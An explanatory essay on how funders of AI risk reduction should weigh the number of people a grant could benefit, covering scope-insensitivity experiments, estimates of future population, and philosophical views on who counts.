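# How funders should weigh the number of beneficiaries when allocating money to AI risk reduction

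## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI risk reduction aims to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. It ranges from technical research on keeping AI systems under human control to defences against people who would use AI as a weapon. Foundations, governments and individual donors pay for this work, and they have to choose between proposals that could benefit vastly different numbers of people. One catastrophe might kill a million people, while another might kill everyone alive and prevent any later generation from existing. Deciding how much weight those differences deserve when money is short involves both ethics and economics. Psychologists have found that the sums people offer to prevent harm often barely rise with the number of victims, and writers on the subject disagree about whether that is a mistake.

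A foundation with $10 million to give away might receive three proposals. A charity wants to hand out bed nets that protect people against malaria. A security group wants to build defences against an attack, planned with the help of AI, that could kill a million people. A research institute wants to study how to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction. The charity can roughly count the people it will reach, while the other two applicants can offer only a lower probability of disaster. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people now alive as the attack would, and the difference is far larger if future people also count.

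When the foundation's staff argue about how much the number of beneficiaries matters, they may be arguing about what an outcome is worth, the most the foundation should pay for it, or the share of the $10 million it should get. The number of beneficiaries affects each of these differently, and much of the disagreement about scale comes from confusing them.

### Worth, price and share

The worth of an outcome is how much better the world is with it than without it. This doesn't depend on the foundation's budget, so preventing a given attack would be just as good if the foundation had twice as much money or none. The number of beneficiaries matters most directly here, because each additional person saved adds to the good done, but people disagree about whom to count. *Nuclear War and Scope Neglect* (Howdle, 2022) retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that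 kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live good lives for millions of years.

In a later survey, which lowered the 99 percent to 80, most people disagreed with Parfit and judged the step from peace to war worse than the step from war to extinction. Howdle explains this as scope neglect, a failure to scale one's judgements to the size of a problem. But people who count only the living would reach the same answer without neglecting scale. Of roughly 8 billion people alive, the war kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. Howdle also reports that most people agreed with Parfit after a reminder of the long-term consequences, which fits the simpler explanation that they had at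 first left future people out.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *What is existential security* explains that this could mean extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. For example, an AI takeover could leave people alive but permanently without a say in their own future. Ord's definition refers to humanity, but a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear that he does not think only humans count. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions the restriction to drastic losses, because less dramatic improvements to the long-run course of civilisation might be worth more in expectation. A foundation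 that agreed would want to see a fourth kind of proposal, such as one on how the arrival of very capable AI might make a distribution of power permanent.

A grant can only reduce the probability of extinction, and the usual unit for that reduction is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point (0.0001). Cutting the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.99 percent, for example, is a reduction of one basis point. With 8 billion people alive, that averts 800,000 deaths in expectation, while a one-basis-point reduction in the probability of the million-death attack averts 100. The funder also has to specify the period over which it measures the risk. A risk of one basis point a year adds up to about one percent over a century, and *What is existential security* points out that even a very low annual risk makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually if it never falls.

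The maximum price is the most a funder should pay for a given benefit, considering what else the money could buy. Suppose bed nets save one life for every $5,000 spent. The foundation should then pay at most $500,000 for defences that avert 100 deaths in expectation, because any larger sum would save more people if spent on nets. If nets became twice as expensive, the maximum price would double to $1 million, even though the value of the defences would not have changed.

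This price rises in proportion to the number of beneficiaries until it reaches the foundation's entire budget of $10 million, which pays for 2,000 lives at $5,000 each. The most the foundation can pay is therefore $10 million, whether it would prevent 3,000 deaths or 800,000. An observer who saw only the payments would conclude that the foundation didn't care about the difference, even though it values every life equally.

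The share of the budget that a proposal should get depends on how much good the next dollar would do there. Economists call this marginal cost-effectiveness, as opposed to the average over all the dollars spent so far. If a bed net charity's first million dollars saved 200 lives and its next million would save 120, its marginal cost-effectiveness is 120 lives per million dollars. The better result from the first million is irrelevant to whether the charity should get the next. The fall from 200 to 120 illustrates diminishing returns, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before, here perhaps because the charity went first to the villages with the most malaria.

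For each of the two AI proposals, the next dollar averts N × Δp deaths in expectation, where N is the number of people the disaster would kill and Δp is how much the dollar reduces the disaster's probability. Counting only people now alive, N is 8,000 times larger for extinction than for the attack. Of the two, the extinction research should therefore get the next dollar if Δp for extinction is more than 1/8,000 of Δp for the attack. A large N makes this test easier to pass but does not guarantee it. If only two teams in the world can do the research, and both already have all the money they can use, another million dollars achieves almost nothing, even though 8 billion lives are at stake. An outcome 8,000 times as valuable also does not warrant 8,000 times the money, because returns may diminish long before the research has absorbed that much.

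### Whether a flat response to numbers is an error

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, means valuing a benefit at nearly the same amount regardless of how many beneficiaries it reaches. In a standard example, people surveyed offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Scope elasticity measures the degree of sensitivity as the percentage by which a valuation rises when the number of beneficiaries rises by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant e, the valuation of N beneficiaries is V = kN^e, where k is also a constant. At an elasticity of 1, the valuation is proportional to the number of beneficiaries, and at 0, the number makes no difference. At 0.5, a hundredfold increase in beneficiaries raises the valuation only tenfold, and the foundation would value preventing extinction at about 89 times as much as preventing the million-death attack.

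An elasticity must refer to a particular quantity, but common usage is loose about which one. LessWrong Wiki's *Scope insensitivity* observes that a measure to save 200,000 birds is a hundred times as effective as one to save 2,000, but arouses nowhere near a hundred times the emotion or willingness to pay. Effectiveness bears on worth and willingness to pay bears on price, while the strength of a feeling measures neither. The foundation in the example has an elasticity of 1 for worth and, beyond 2,000 lives, an elasticity of 0 for price, and it is not mistaken to have both.

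Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, treats the flat response as an error. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that people picture one exhausted bird whatever the number of birds. He advises anyone who wants to do good effectively to think with the part of the brain that processes "unexciting inky zeroes on paper". His argument has reached donors as well as students of psychology. *Scope neglect*, a reference page of the effective altruism movement, lists the post under the movement's handbook. The movement tries to work out how to help others most with given resources.

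In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky extends the charge to catastrophes. The worst in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. He writes that when people consider 500 million deaths, or extinction, they seem to enter a "different mode of thinking", in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps the human species does not deserve to survive.

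Ord uses scope neglect to explain why existential risk gets less attention than its stakes warrant. He argues in *The Precipice* that people treat any nuclear war as an utter disaster, and so fail to distinguish a war between countries with a handful of weapons, which would kill millions, from a war with thousands of weapons, which would kill a thousand times as many and might end humanity's future. The distinction matters, according to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whom Howdle quotes, because civilisation can withstand a few nuclear weapons, as it did in the Second World War, but might not survive a larger number. On that view, the death toll matters both for the lives lost and for its effect on everyone who might have lived later.

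*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* applies the idea of scope neglect to AI, but notes that without a rigorous assessment of both impact and likelihood, people may overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe as well as underestimate it. If a valuation that ignores the number of people affected is right for medium harms, it is too high for small ones and too low for large ones. Scope neglect alone therefore does not establish that extinction risk gets too little money. That conclusion also requires an estimate of what the money would achieve.

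Critics answer that what people pay depends on what they have. A commenter under *Scope Insensitivity* imagines being willing to spend $100 to save 10 swans, and calculates that saving 100,000 swans at the same rate would take $1,000,000, which the commenter does not have. As the sum rises, the sacrifice goes from a night out to a small vacation to a car or a year's rent, and the pain of paying grows faster than the number of swans. Other commenters suggest that larger problems come to the attention of more people. If so, total contributions could still be proportional to the size of the problem even if each person gives the same amount.

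Another objection is that each participant in the bird survey answered a question about only one number of birds. No fact about the world makes $80 the wrong amount to offer for 2,000 birds, and it is hard to say what amount would have shown that the respondent was unbiased. Several answers from one person might be inconsistent with each other, but even consistent offers need not rise in proportion to the number of birds, which would mean offering $8 million for 200 million birds.

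The point about single answers is correct, but it is a better defense of individual people than of the overall pattern in their answers. Researchers who compare similar groups can see whether the number changed the average answer, and if it barely did, that needs explaining. Yudkowsky replied to the swan argument that he had failed to convey a "gigantic body of supporting evidence". Another commenter countered that the literature also contains much counterevidence, and that it doesn't suggest what the right degree of sensitivity would be. The critics are right on that last point, because experiments of this kind can show how much people's valuations rise with numbers but not how much they should.

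The argument from limited means soundly explains why the foundation with $10 million would pay no more for 800,000 lives than for 3,000, but it is a much weaker defence of ignoring numbers when choosing between proposals. One commenter proposed asking people how they would spend a fixed amount of cash that must go to charity. A foundation is in that position because it has already set its $10 million aside, so it has to compare only the proposals with each other, not with a car or a year's rent. If two grants cost the same and lower the probability of their respective disasters equally, a shortage of money is no reason to treat a million deaths and 8 billion deaths alike. The appeal to fair shares is also weaker for a funder large enough to supply much of a field's money, since it cannot assume that others will make up the difference.

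A funder that still gave the two grants equal weight would have to believe that the additional lives add little value. That can be reasonable in some cases. One commenter notes that a small number of rescued birds will quickly breed until they fill their ecological niche, so rescuing more of them does less good than you would expect from counting them. Whether something similar is true of people depends on ethics and on how recovery after a disaster works, not on the size of the budget.

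A funder therefore has to decide who counts and how value depends on their number before it can estimate what a dollar achieves. It needs that estimate to set its budget and divide the money. It can then compare the result with formal models and other funders' practice, and check whether its grants are consistent with one another.

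## What experiments show about how people respond to numbers

Whether it is a mistake to respond only weakly to numbers depends on how weak the response is and what causes it. Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people the most they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as cleaner rivers or the survival of wild birds. Governments use the answers to work out what polluters owe for damage to nature, and the best-known experiment on scope insensitivity arose from such a case.

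### Birds, wilderness and drinking water

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to rely on contingent valuation to claim damages, and it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method's accuracy. The company stood to gain if the method looked unreliable, but Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes that Exxon had no influence on the choice of topics or how the team conducted the studies.

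Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed people at two shopping malls about migrating waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil. They gave each person, at random, one of three questionnaires, which differed in how many birds a programme to cover the ponds would save. They chose the numbers to match the range of bird deaths in real oil spills.

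| Birds saved | People asked | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The group with the largest number offered $8 more than the group with the smallest, for 198,000 more birds. That comes to 0.004 cents for each additional bird, a thousandth of the 4 cents per bird offered for the first 2,000. The scope elasticity is about 0.02.

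The offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in average offer between the smallest and largest programmes runs from minus $21 to plus $37. Even at the top of that range, the elasticity would be only about 0.08. The study therefore can't establish that the number of birds had no effect, but it rules out a nearly proportional effect.

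People's attitudes made more difference than the number of birds. In Desvousges and colleagues' final linear models, people who considered any waterfowl death a serious problem were willing to pay $39 to $62 more than others, depending on the questionnaire, and people who had hunted waterfowl were willing to pay $42 to $112 more. The offers therefore seem to have expressed how strongly people felt about waterfowl in general, and a hundredfold change in the number of birds barely altered that feeling.

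Yudkowsky collected similar results in *Scope Insensitivity*. Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up the polluted lakes in one part of the province. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one, an elasticity of about 0.06.

People took somewhat more notice of numbers in a study of chlorinated drinking water, where human lives were at stake. When the stated risk of death rose by a factor of 600, the average payment to avoid it rose from $3.78 to $15.23. That is an elasticity of about 0.22, ten times that of the bird study, but a payment in proportion to the risk would have been about $2,300.

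Yudkowsky credits the figures to the economist Richard Carson and the sociologist Robert Cameron Mitchell, who studied this risk in a small town in southern Illinois. In *Public Preferences Towards Environmental Risks*, they explain that it comes from trihalomethanes, by-products of the chlorine that protects drinking water from bacteria. These chemicals are weak carcinogens that take a long time to cause cancer, and scientists disagreed about how weak they are. A resident who knew this might have doubted the higher risk figure and reasonably responded less to it. Mitchell and Carson (1986) did try to make the risk understandable, spending most of their effort on developing and testing the questionnaire, beginning with long interviews and focus groups.

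People also seem to judge a number of lives as a fraction of a larger total. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, a health programme for Rwandan refugees won far more support when it would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 (41 percent) than in a camp of 250,000 (under 2 percent). In the same research, the number of lives a cure had to save before people would fund it was much higher for a disease that killed 290,000 people a year than for one that killed 15,000. A funder who reasons like this would undervalue a grant that averts 100 deaths in expectation from an attack that could kill a million, because 100 is such a small fraction of a million.

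### What economists say in defence of the answers

The swan commenter's argument about limited income is correct for large sums. Offers proportional to the number of birds would have averaged $8,000 in the third group, which few shoppers could afford. But limited income can't explain why the average stopped at $88 instead of reaching $200 or $300. Some people in every group offered $1,000 or more. If income had been holding offers down, richer households should have offered more, but income had no significant effect in any group in the linear models.

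In a 1996 paper, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene considered several possible causes of the flat response, including budget limits and "warm glow", the satisfaction of having done one's duty. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, they found that multiplying the number of lives saved by ten had no effect. Budget limits stop people from paying more for a larger benefit only when the payment is large enough to strain their finances, but someone paying for a warm glow has no reason to pay more even when the extra would be a few dollars. The drinking-water payments are hard to explain by budgets alone, because they were far below what most households could afford.

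Economists also point out that further units of almost any good are worth less than the first. Someone might care a great deal that some birds survive and much less about how many. But for this to explain the bird study, the second to hundredth batches of 2,000 birds would together have to be worth only a tenth of the first batch. If someone's preferences really fall off that steeply, they are probably paying for something other than the birds.

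A further defence is that respondents may be treating the question as a request to contribute to a good cause, and offering what seems a decent amount, rather than pricing what the researcher had in mind. An experiment in Baron and Nicholas Maxwell's *Cost of public goods affects willingness to pay for them* (1996) supports this. The researchers described waste sites near cities, stated how many people each would affect over 50 years and what a full or partial cleanup would cost, and asked people for the most they would pay. The stated cost affected people's answers, even though it has no bearing on how much good a cleanup does. Perhaps they took the cost as a guide to their fair share.

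If this defence is right, the respondents may have made no mistake, but a funder can learn very little from their answers about the value of the benefit. A foundation could not conclude from the $80 and $88 that 200,000 birds are worth only a tenth more than 2,000, because the respondents were not comparing the numbers of birds.

### The adding-up test

People's responses can be flat because each additional unit is worth less to them or because their income is limited, so a flat response alone doesn't show an error. Economists devised the adding-up test to get around this problem. It compares what people would pay for a whole with what they would pay in total for its parts, offered one after another.

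Researchers would need three groups to apply the test to the birds. They would ask people in the first group what they would pay to save 2,000 birds, and the average answer would be A. They would tell people in the second group that they had already paid A and that those 2,000 birds were safe, then ask what they would pay to save the other 198,000. The average answer would be B. People in the third group would say what they would pay to save all 200,000 birds, giving an average of C. If people have settled preferences, A + B should equal C.

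The equation holds however quickly the value of additional birds falls, because the fall lowers B and C equally. It also holds when income is limited, because the people who state B have already paid A. If A is $80 and C is $88, B must be $8. If the second group offered $70 instead, people would be paying $150 for the birds in two parts and $88 for the same birds all at once. The two answers would be inconsistent under any theory of what birds are worth. Desvousges and colleagues had no group that priced the remaining 198,000 birds, so their results could reflect either a very steep fall in value or inconsistency.

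The test has two limits. People may not believe that somebody has already rescued the first 2,000 birds, in which case they are answering a different question. Also, passing shows only that a person's answers are consistent with each other. Someone who cares about the first 2,000 birds and no others would pass, and so would someone who values every bird equally.

It is still more demanding than the ordinary scope test, which checks only whether people offer significantly more for a larger benefit. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that with about 1,000 people per group, the difference between their model's estimates of $59 for 2,000 birds and $71 for 200,000 would have been statistically significant. The survey would then have passed the scope test, even though the estimate rose only about 20% for 100 times as many birds. A funder who reads that a survey "passed a scope test" should therefore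 ask for the elasticity. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train discussed the difference between a detectable response and an adequate one in a 2012 paper.

### An experiment with government officials

People who put a price on public programmes for a living might do it better than shoppers, who rarely have to. The economist Mattie Toma and the public policy researcher Elizabeth Bell tested this on American federal officials. Their experiment also provides evidence about error, because they gave people the same facts in different forms and observed whether the answers changed.

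*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) reports a survey of officials conducted through the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a government unit that tests public programmes. Toma and Bell invited 1,469 officials whose work involves interpreting evidence or deciding which programmes to adopt, and 191 from 22 agencies completed the survey (13 percent). Most held senior grades. Each read six descriptions of hypothetical programmes, often from their own field, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease.

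Each description stated how many people the programme would reach, the type of outcome it would change and how long the effect would last. Toma and Bell randomly varied whether each of these was high or low. The outcome was either one that ultimately matters, such as better health, or only a step towards it, such as a click on an advertisement for a health group. When it was only a step, the description also stated how many clicks led to the outcome that mattered.

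They multiplied these quantities to get the programme's impact in person-years. Suppose a programme reaches 1 million people and makes 10 percent of them click who otherwise would not have. If one click in 100 leads to the final outcome, and the effect lasts a year, the impact is

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

The best version of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst, with other versions in between. For each programme, the official chose the highest cost at which it would still be worth funding from the department's budget, from a list running from under $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell then estimated the elasticity, which is the slope of the logarithm of that cost against the logarithm of the impact, after removing differences between officials and between programmes.

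The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact* estimates how much more officials would pay for a programme as its impact increased. The elasticity for overall impact was 0.33 (90 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.45), so a thousandfold increase in impact raised the amount they would pay by a factor of about ten. The elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.24, so officials would pay about 1.7 times as much for a programme that reached ten times as many people. They responded most to how long the effect lasted, perhaps because days and years are easier to picture than thousands of strangers.

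Toma and Bell also tested two aids. In the side-by-side condition, officials saw two versions of a programme on one screen, identical except that one had a lower value for one feature. In the calculator condition, they saw one programme, with the annual cost per person who would benefit shown next to each possible total cost. The researchers ran a similar experiment with a representative sample of 500 Americans, in which they tested both aids together.

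| Elasticity of the price officials or the public would pay | Officials | General public |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to overall impact, no aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| With respect to people reached, no aid | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| With respect to duration, no aid | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| With respect to type of outcome, no aid | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Overall impact, side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Overall impact, with the calculator | 0.53 | 0.38 |
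| Overall impact, both aids | not tested | 0.60 |

The side-by-side view raised the officials' elasticity by 0.26 and the calculator by 0.20. Both effects are statistically significant, but they don't differ significantly from each other. These figures come from the working paper. The journal version, *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024), reports the same baselines and an average effect for the two aids of 0.20 among officials and 0.21 among the public.

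The table does not clearly show that expertise makes people more sensitive to numbers. The gap of 0.33 to 0.21 could well be chance (p = 0.147), and the public's estimate for the number of people reached is higher than the officials'. Experience does seem to matter among the officials. Those who saw programmes from their own field responded significantly more to impact, as did those who felt more certain of their answers. Taking longer to answer made no difference.

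### Why the aids point to error

The calculator added no new information, because an official could have worked out the cost per person from the description. Anyone with a settled view of the programme's worth should have given the same price with or without it. The prices changed, so at least one set of answers did not express settled preferences.

Toma and Bell use a simple model of this. An official puts weight w on impact and the rest on other things, such as political appeal. Because impact is hard to translate into dollars, the official moves only a fraction λ of the way from a prior guess towards what the evidence implies. The official's response to impact is therefore λ × w. The aids make the translation easier, so they should raise λ without changing w, which is a preference.

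We can use this to estimate roughly how much of the flatness is error. If the side-by-side view did not push officials beyond what they really prefer, w must be at least 0.59, because λ can't exceed 1. Without the aid, λ × w was 0.33, so λ was at most 0.33 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.56. On these assumptions, the difficulty of the task made the officials' response at least 44 percent weaker than their own preferences would imply.

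People's views on the right response also support this reading. In another version of the experiment, Toma and Bell asked members of the public by what factor the value of a programme should rise when its impact rises tenfold. The most common answer and the median were both ten. When participants were asked what factor people would actually use, their median guess was nine. Fewer than a tenth guessed an elasticity as low as the one in the experiments, although they had just done a version of the task themselves. People seem to endorse a proportional response and to believe, wrongly, that they and others give one.

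The aids worked mainly by lowering the prices people put on weak programmes, and barely changed the prices they put on the highest-impact ones. A funder worried about scope insensitivity might therefore look for grants that reach few people and cost too much before concluding that its largest grants are too small. However, the result concerns ordinary programmes and may not hold for catastrophes.

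The more sensitive answers may not be the correct ones. An official who sees two programmes that differ in a single line can guess that the researchers want that line to matter. Seeing programmes side by side also helped officials recognise which was better more than it helped them judge by how much. Each pair included the best version of a programme, which officials rated well above the others, but they rated versions with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of its impact similarly. Toma and Bell caution that people put more weight on whatever a presentation makes easy to evaluate, whether or not it deserves that weight.

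This objection applies less to the calculator, because it lets people use a rule that makes sense outside the experiment. An official who decides that $500 a year is reasonable to spend on helping one person can pick the total that works out to $500 per person. Anyone who chose the same figure every time would have an elasticity of 1, without having to imagine a million people.

Other research has found that large sums are easier to judge per person. Toma and Bell cite experiments in which members of the public were better at telling federal spending figures apart when researchers converted them into dollars per person. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* reports a similar effect for American wealth. The richest tenth of Americans hold about three times as much as everyone else combined, so their average wealth is 27 times the average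 among everyone else. People who saw the comparison of averages were significantly more in favour of redistribution than those who saw the equivalent comparison of totals.

Even with an aid, the officials' elasticity stayed near 0.6, where a thousandfold increase in impact raises the price about sixtyfold. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is error. Some of it may be preference, since an official may gain something from launching a programme of any size. The question also concerned the department's budget, so the answers were the most officials would pay rather than what they thought the programmes were worth. Doubt that a programme could work as well for millions as for thousands probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the instructions told officials to assume that it would, and their certainty didn't fall as impact rose.

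The sample is another limitation. Bell and Toma planned to survey 500 officials but found recruitment harder than expected, according to their registration of the experiment, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2021). Many participants knew that the researchers had chosen them for their involvement in evaluation, and they should have been unusually attentive to evidence, which makes the low elasticity more striking. However, the median official finished the survey in 23 minutes, while a real funding decision can take months and involve many people. In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, Markus Goldstein describes the answers as closer to first impressions and notes that they leave out the political pressures of a real decision.

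Staff at a foundation that funds AI risk reduction may spend weeks on a proposal and already compare it with others, which could make them more sensitive to the number of beneficiaries than the officials were. But they also have to judge small changes in the probability of enormous losses, which none of the officials had to do. If they responded to the number of people as the officials did, with an elasticity of 0.24, they would value preventing the extinction of 8 billion people about nine times as much as preventing a million deaths. This calculation applies the estimate far outside the range of the programmes that produced it, so it illustrates how large the problem could be and does not predict what foundation staff would do.

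Officials who had already used one of the aids were no more sensitive to the numbers when they later assessed a programme without it. A foundation that wants the benefit would have to build the comparison into every decision, since a single training session would probably not be enough.

### Judgments about human extinction

Experiments on extinction test a different kind of response to scale, because the largest loss may be to people who do not yet exist. The survey that Howdle described appeared in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. They questioned 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most judged going from peace to 80 percent dead to be worse than going from 80 percent dead to extinction.

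Schubert and his colleagues then changed the question to find out why. More people judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the victims were zebras instead of humans, when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and when survival would lead to an extremely good future. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering, and so overlook what extinction would prevent.

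The sterilisation version is especially useful for distinguishing this from scope insensitivity. Sterilising 80 percent of humanity affects four times as many living people as sterilising the remaining 20 percent, so someone who counted only the living should still regard the first step as worse. More people nevertheless chose the second, although the numbers had not changed. With the deaths removed, they apparently began to count future people, whom they had left out before.

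We can learn little from the answers about how much the participants valued those future people. The first step kills 4.8 billion more living people than the second, so someone who counts every life equally will judge the second step worse if they value humanity's future at more than 4.8 billion lives. Someone who values it at 5 billion lives would give the same answer as someone who values it at many trillions, but they would disagree by a factor of more than a thousand about how much a funder should pay to protect it.

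## Deciding who counts and how their number adds to value

People who answer a survey can leave the value of future generations vague, but a funder has to decide whose lives to count.

### Three head-counts

The narrowest count includes only the people alive now, about 8 billion. A wider one adds the next few generations, whose number demographers can project. In 2019 the United Nations expected world population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Assuming roughly ten billion new lives per century, the next three centuries would add 30 billion people to those already alive.

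The widest count includes everyone who might ever live. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Their argument depends on the expected number of future people, which is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. They take their scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, 10^14 people (100 trillion) are still to come. Settling the solar system would raise that to 10^27, and filling the Milky Way with conscious digital beings would raise it to 10^45.

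The average number of future people depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that a person takes seriously. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 the lowest reasonable estimate. They also run their argument with 10^18 and 10^14, so that it doesn't rest only on small chances of space settlement. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper derives 10^14 differently, from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth remains habitable.

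| Whom the funder counts | Number of people | Lives saved in expectation by cutting extinction risk by one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| Also the next three centuries | 38 billion | 3.8 million |
| Everyone, restricted estimate | 10^14 | 10 billion |
| Everyone, low estimate | 10^18 | 100 trillion |
| Everyone, main estimate | 10^24 | 10^20 |

Counting three centuries of descendants multiplies the value of a basis point of risk reduction by less than five. Counting the whole future, even at the lowest estimate, multiplies it by another 2,600. A funder can therefore care a great deal about its great-grandchildren's generation and still use numbers far smaller than those of longtermists, which depend on the belief that the future will be very long.

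Greaves and MacAskill apply these counts to AI. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes, which would lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on the restricted estimate, or a trillion lives on the main estimate. By comparison, $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. They admit that no hard evidence supports the cost figures, which matter much more if only a few generations count.

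### Person-affecting and total views

According to the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, including the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist. A happy person born because humanity survived adds to the value of survival just as a rescued person does, so funders who hold this view would count all future people as well as those alive today. This reasoning assumes that future lives will be good on average. If they would be bad, the same view implies that preventing extinction does harm.

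On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction next year would deprive 8 billion people of the rest of their lives. The people who would have been born later would never exist, so they would lose nothing and would not count. If extinction came in 2100 instead, only the people alive then would count, including many not yet born today, because they would exist whether or not it happened.

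Each view has a well-known problem. The total view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The person-affecting view makes it hard to explain why it is bad to create someone who will only suffer, since that person would not otherwise have existed.

The choice of who counts matters less for some AI risks than for extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe an AI system that takes control of civilisation, and a dictator who uses AI to make an ideology permanent. In both cases, a huge population might exist whatever people do now, but how well it lives could depend on what they do. Improving those lives could therefore count as benefiting a vast number of people, even on a person-affecting view.

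The implications of a person-affecting view depend on how it treats identity. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people are born. On a narrow person-affecting view, one cannot compare two futures with different inhabitants, so a permanent dictatorship would be no worse for the people born under it. A wide view matches people in one future with people in the other and compares how well the two people in each pair fare. Greaves and MacAskill reject the narrow version as implausible, and climate change helps show why. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who they are.

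A foundation that holds a wide person-affecting view should therefore use different numbers of beneficiaries for different AI grants. It should count about 8 billion people for research that prevents only extinction. It could count 10^14 or more for work that keeps a small group from using AI to seize permanent power, provided the effects last.

Both views usually give a life the same weight whenever it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill concede that discounting future welfare at even a modest rate would defeat their argument. At 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about as much as 100 years without discounting, so ten billion lives per century forever count as about ten billion lives. Philosophers almost universally reject such a discount. Economists are less united, and in a survey of experts on discounting, 38 percent agreed with a rate of zero. A funder who gives every life equal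 weight can still discount the future because there may be nobody alive then.

### If the risk stays high

David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but challenges the very large counts of future people. People who consider existential risk overwhelmingly important often also think it is very high. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues that these beliefs conflict, because a species that faces a high risk of extinction every century probably has few centuries left to protect.

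In his simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk r every century, and each century it survives has value v. At a risk of 20 percent, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth of human life. If a funder cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow, so the benefit is f × r × v/r = fv. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life.

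The same model can be used to estimate how many lives depend on survival. At ten billion lives per century, survival is worth 50 billion lives if the risk stays at 20 percent per century, and 10 trillion if it stays at 0.1 percent. A funder who expects high risk to last should therefore use a figure close to the number of people in the next few generations, even if it holds the total view. Even if the value of each century rises with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

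A "time of perils", in which risk is temporarily high and then falls permanently to a very low level, could justify the larger counts. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, if humanity faces a 20 percent risk in every century until the danger passes. The results below express that value as a number of present centuries of human life.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
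|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this is likely. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by uniting instead of acting as rival nations. But many nations already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting them would multiply the number whose safety each government cares about by at most 20, and risk has to fall by much more than a factor of 20. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send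 one towards it.

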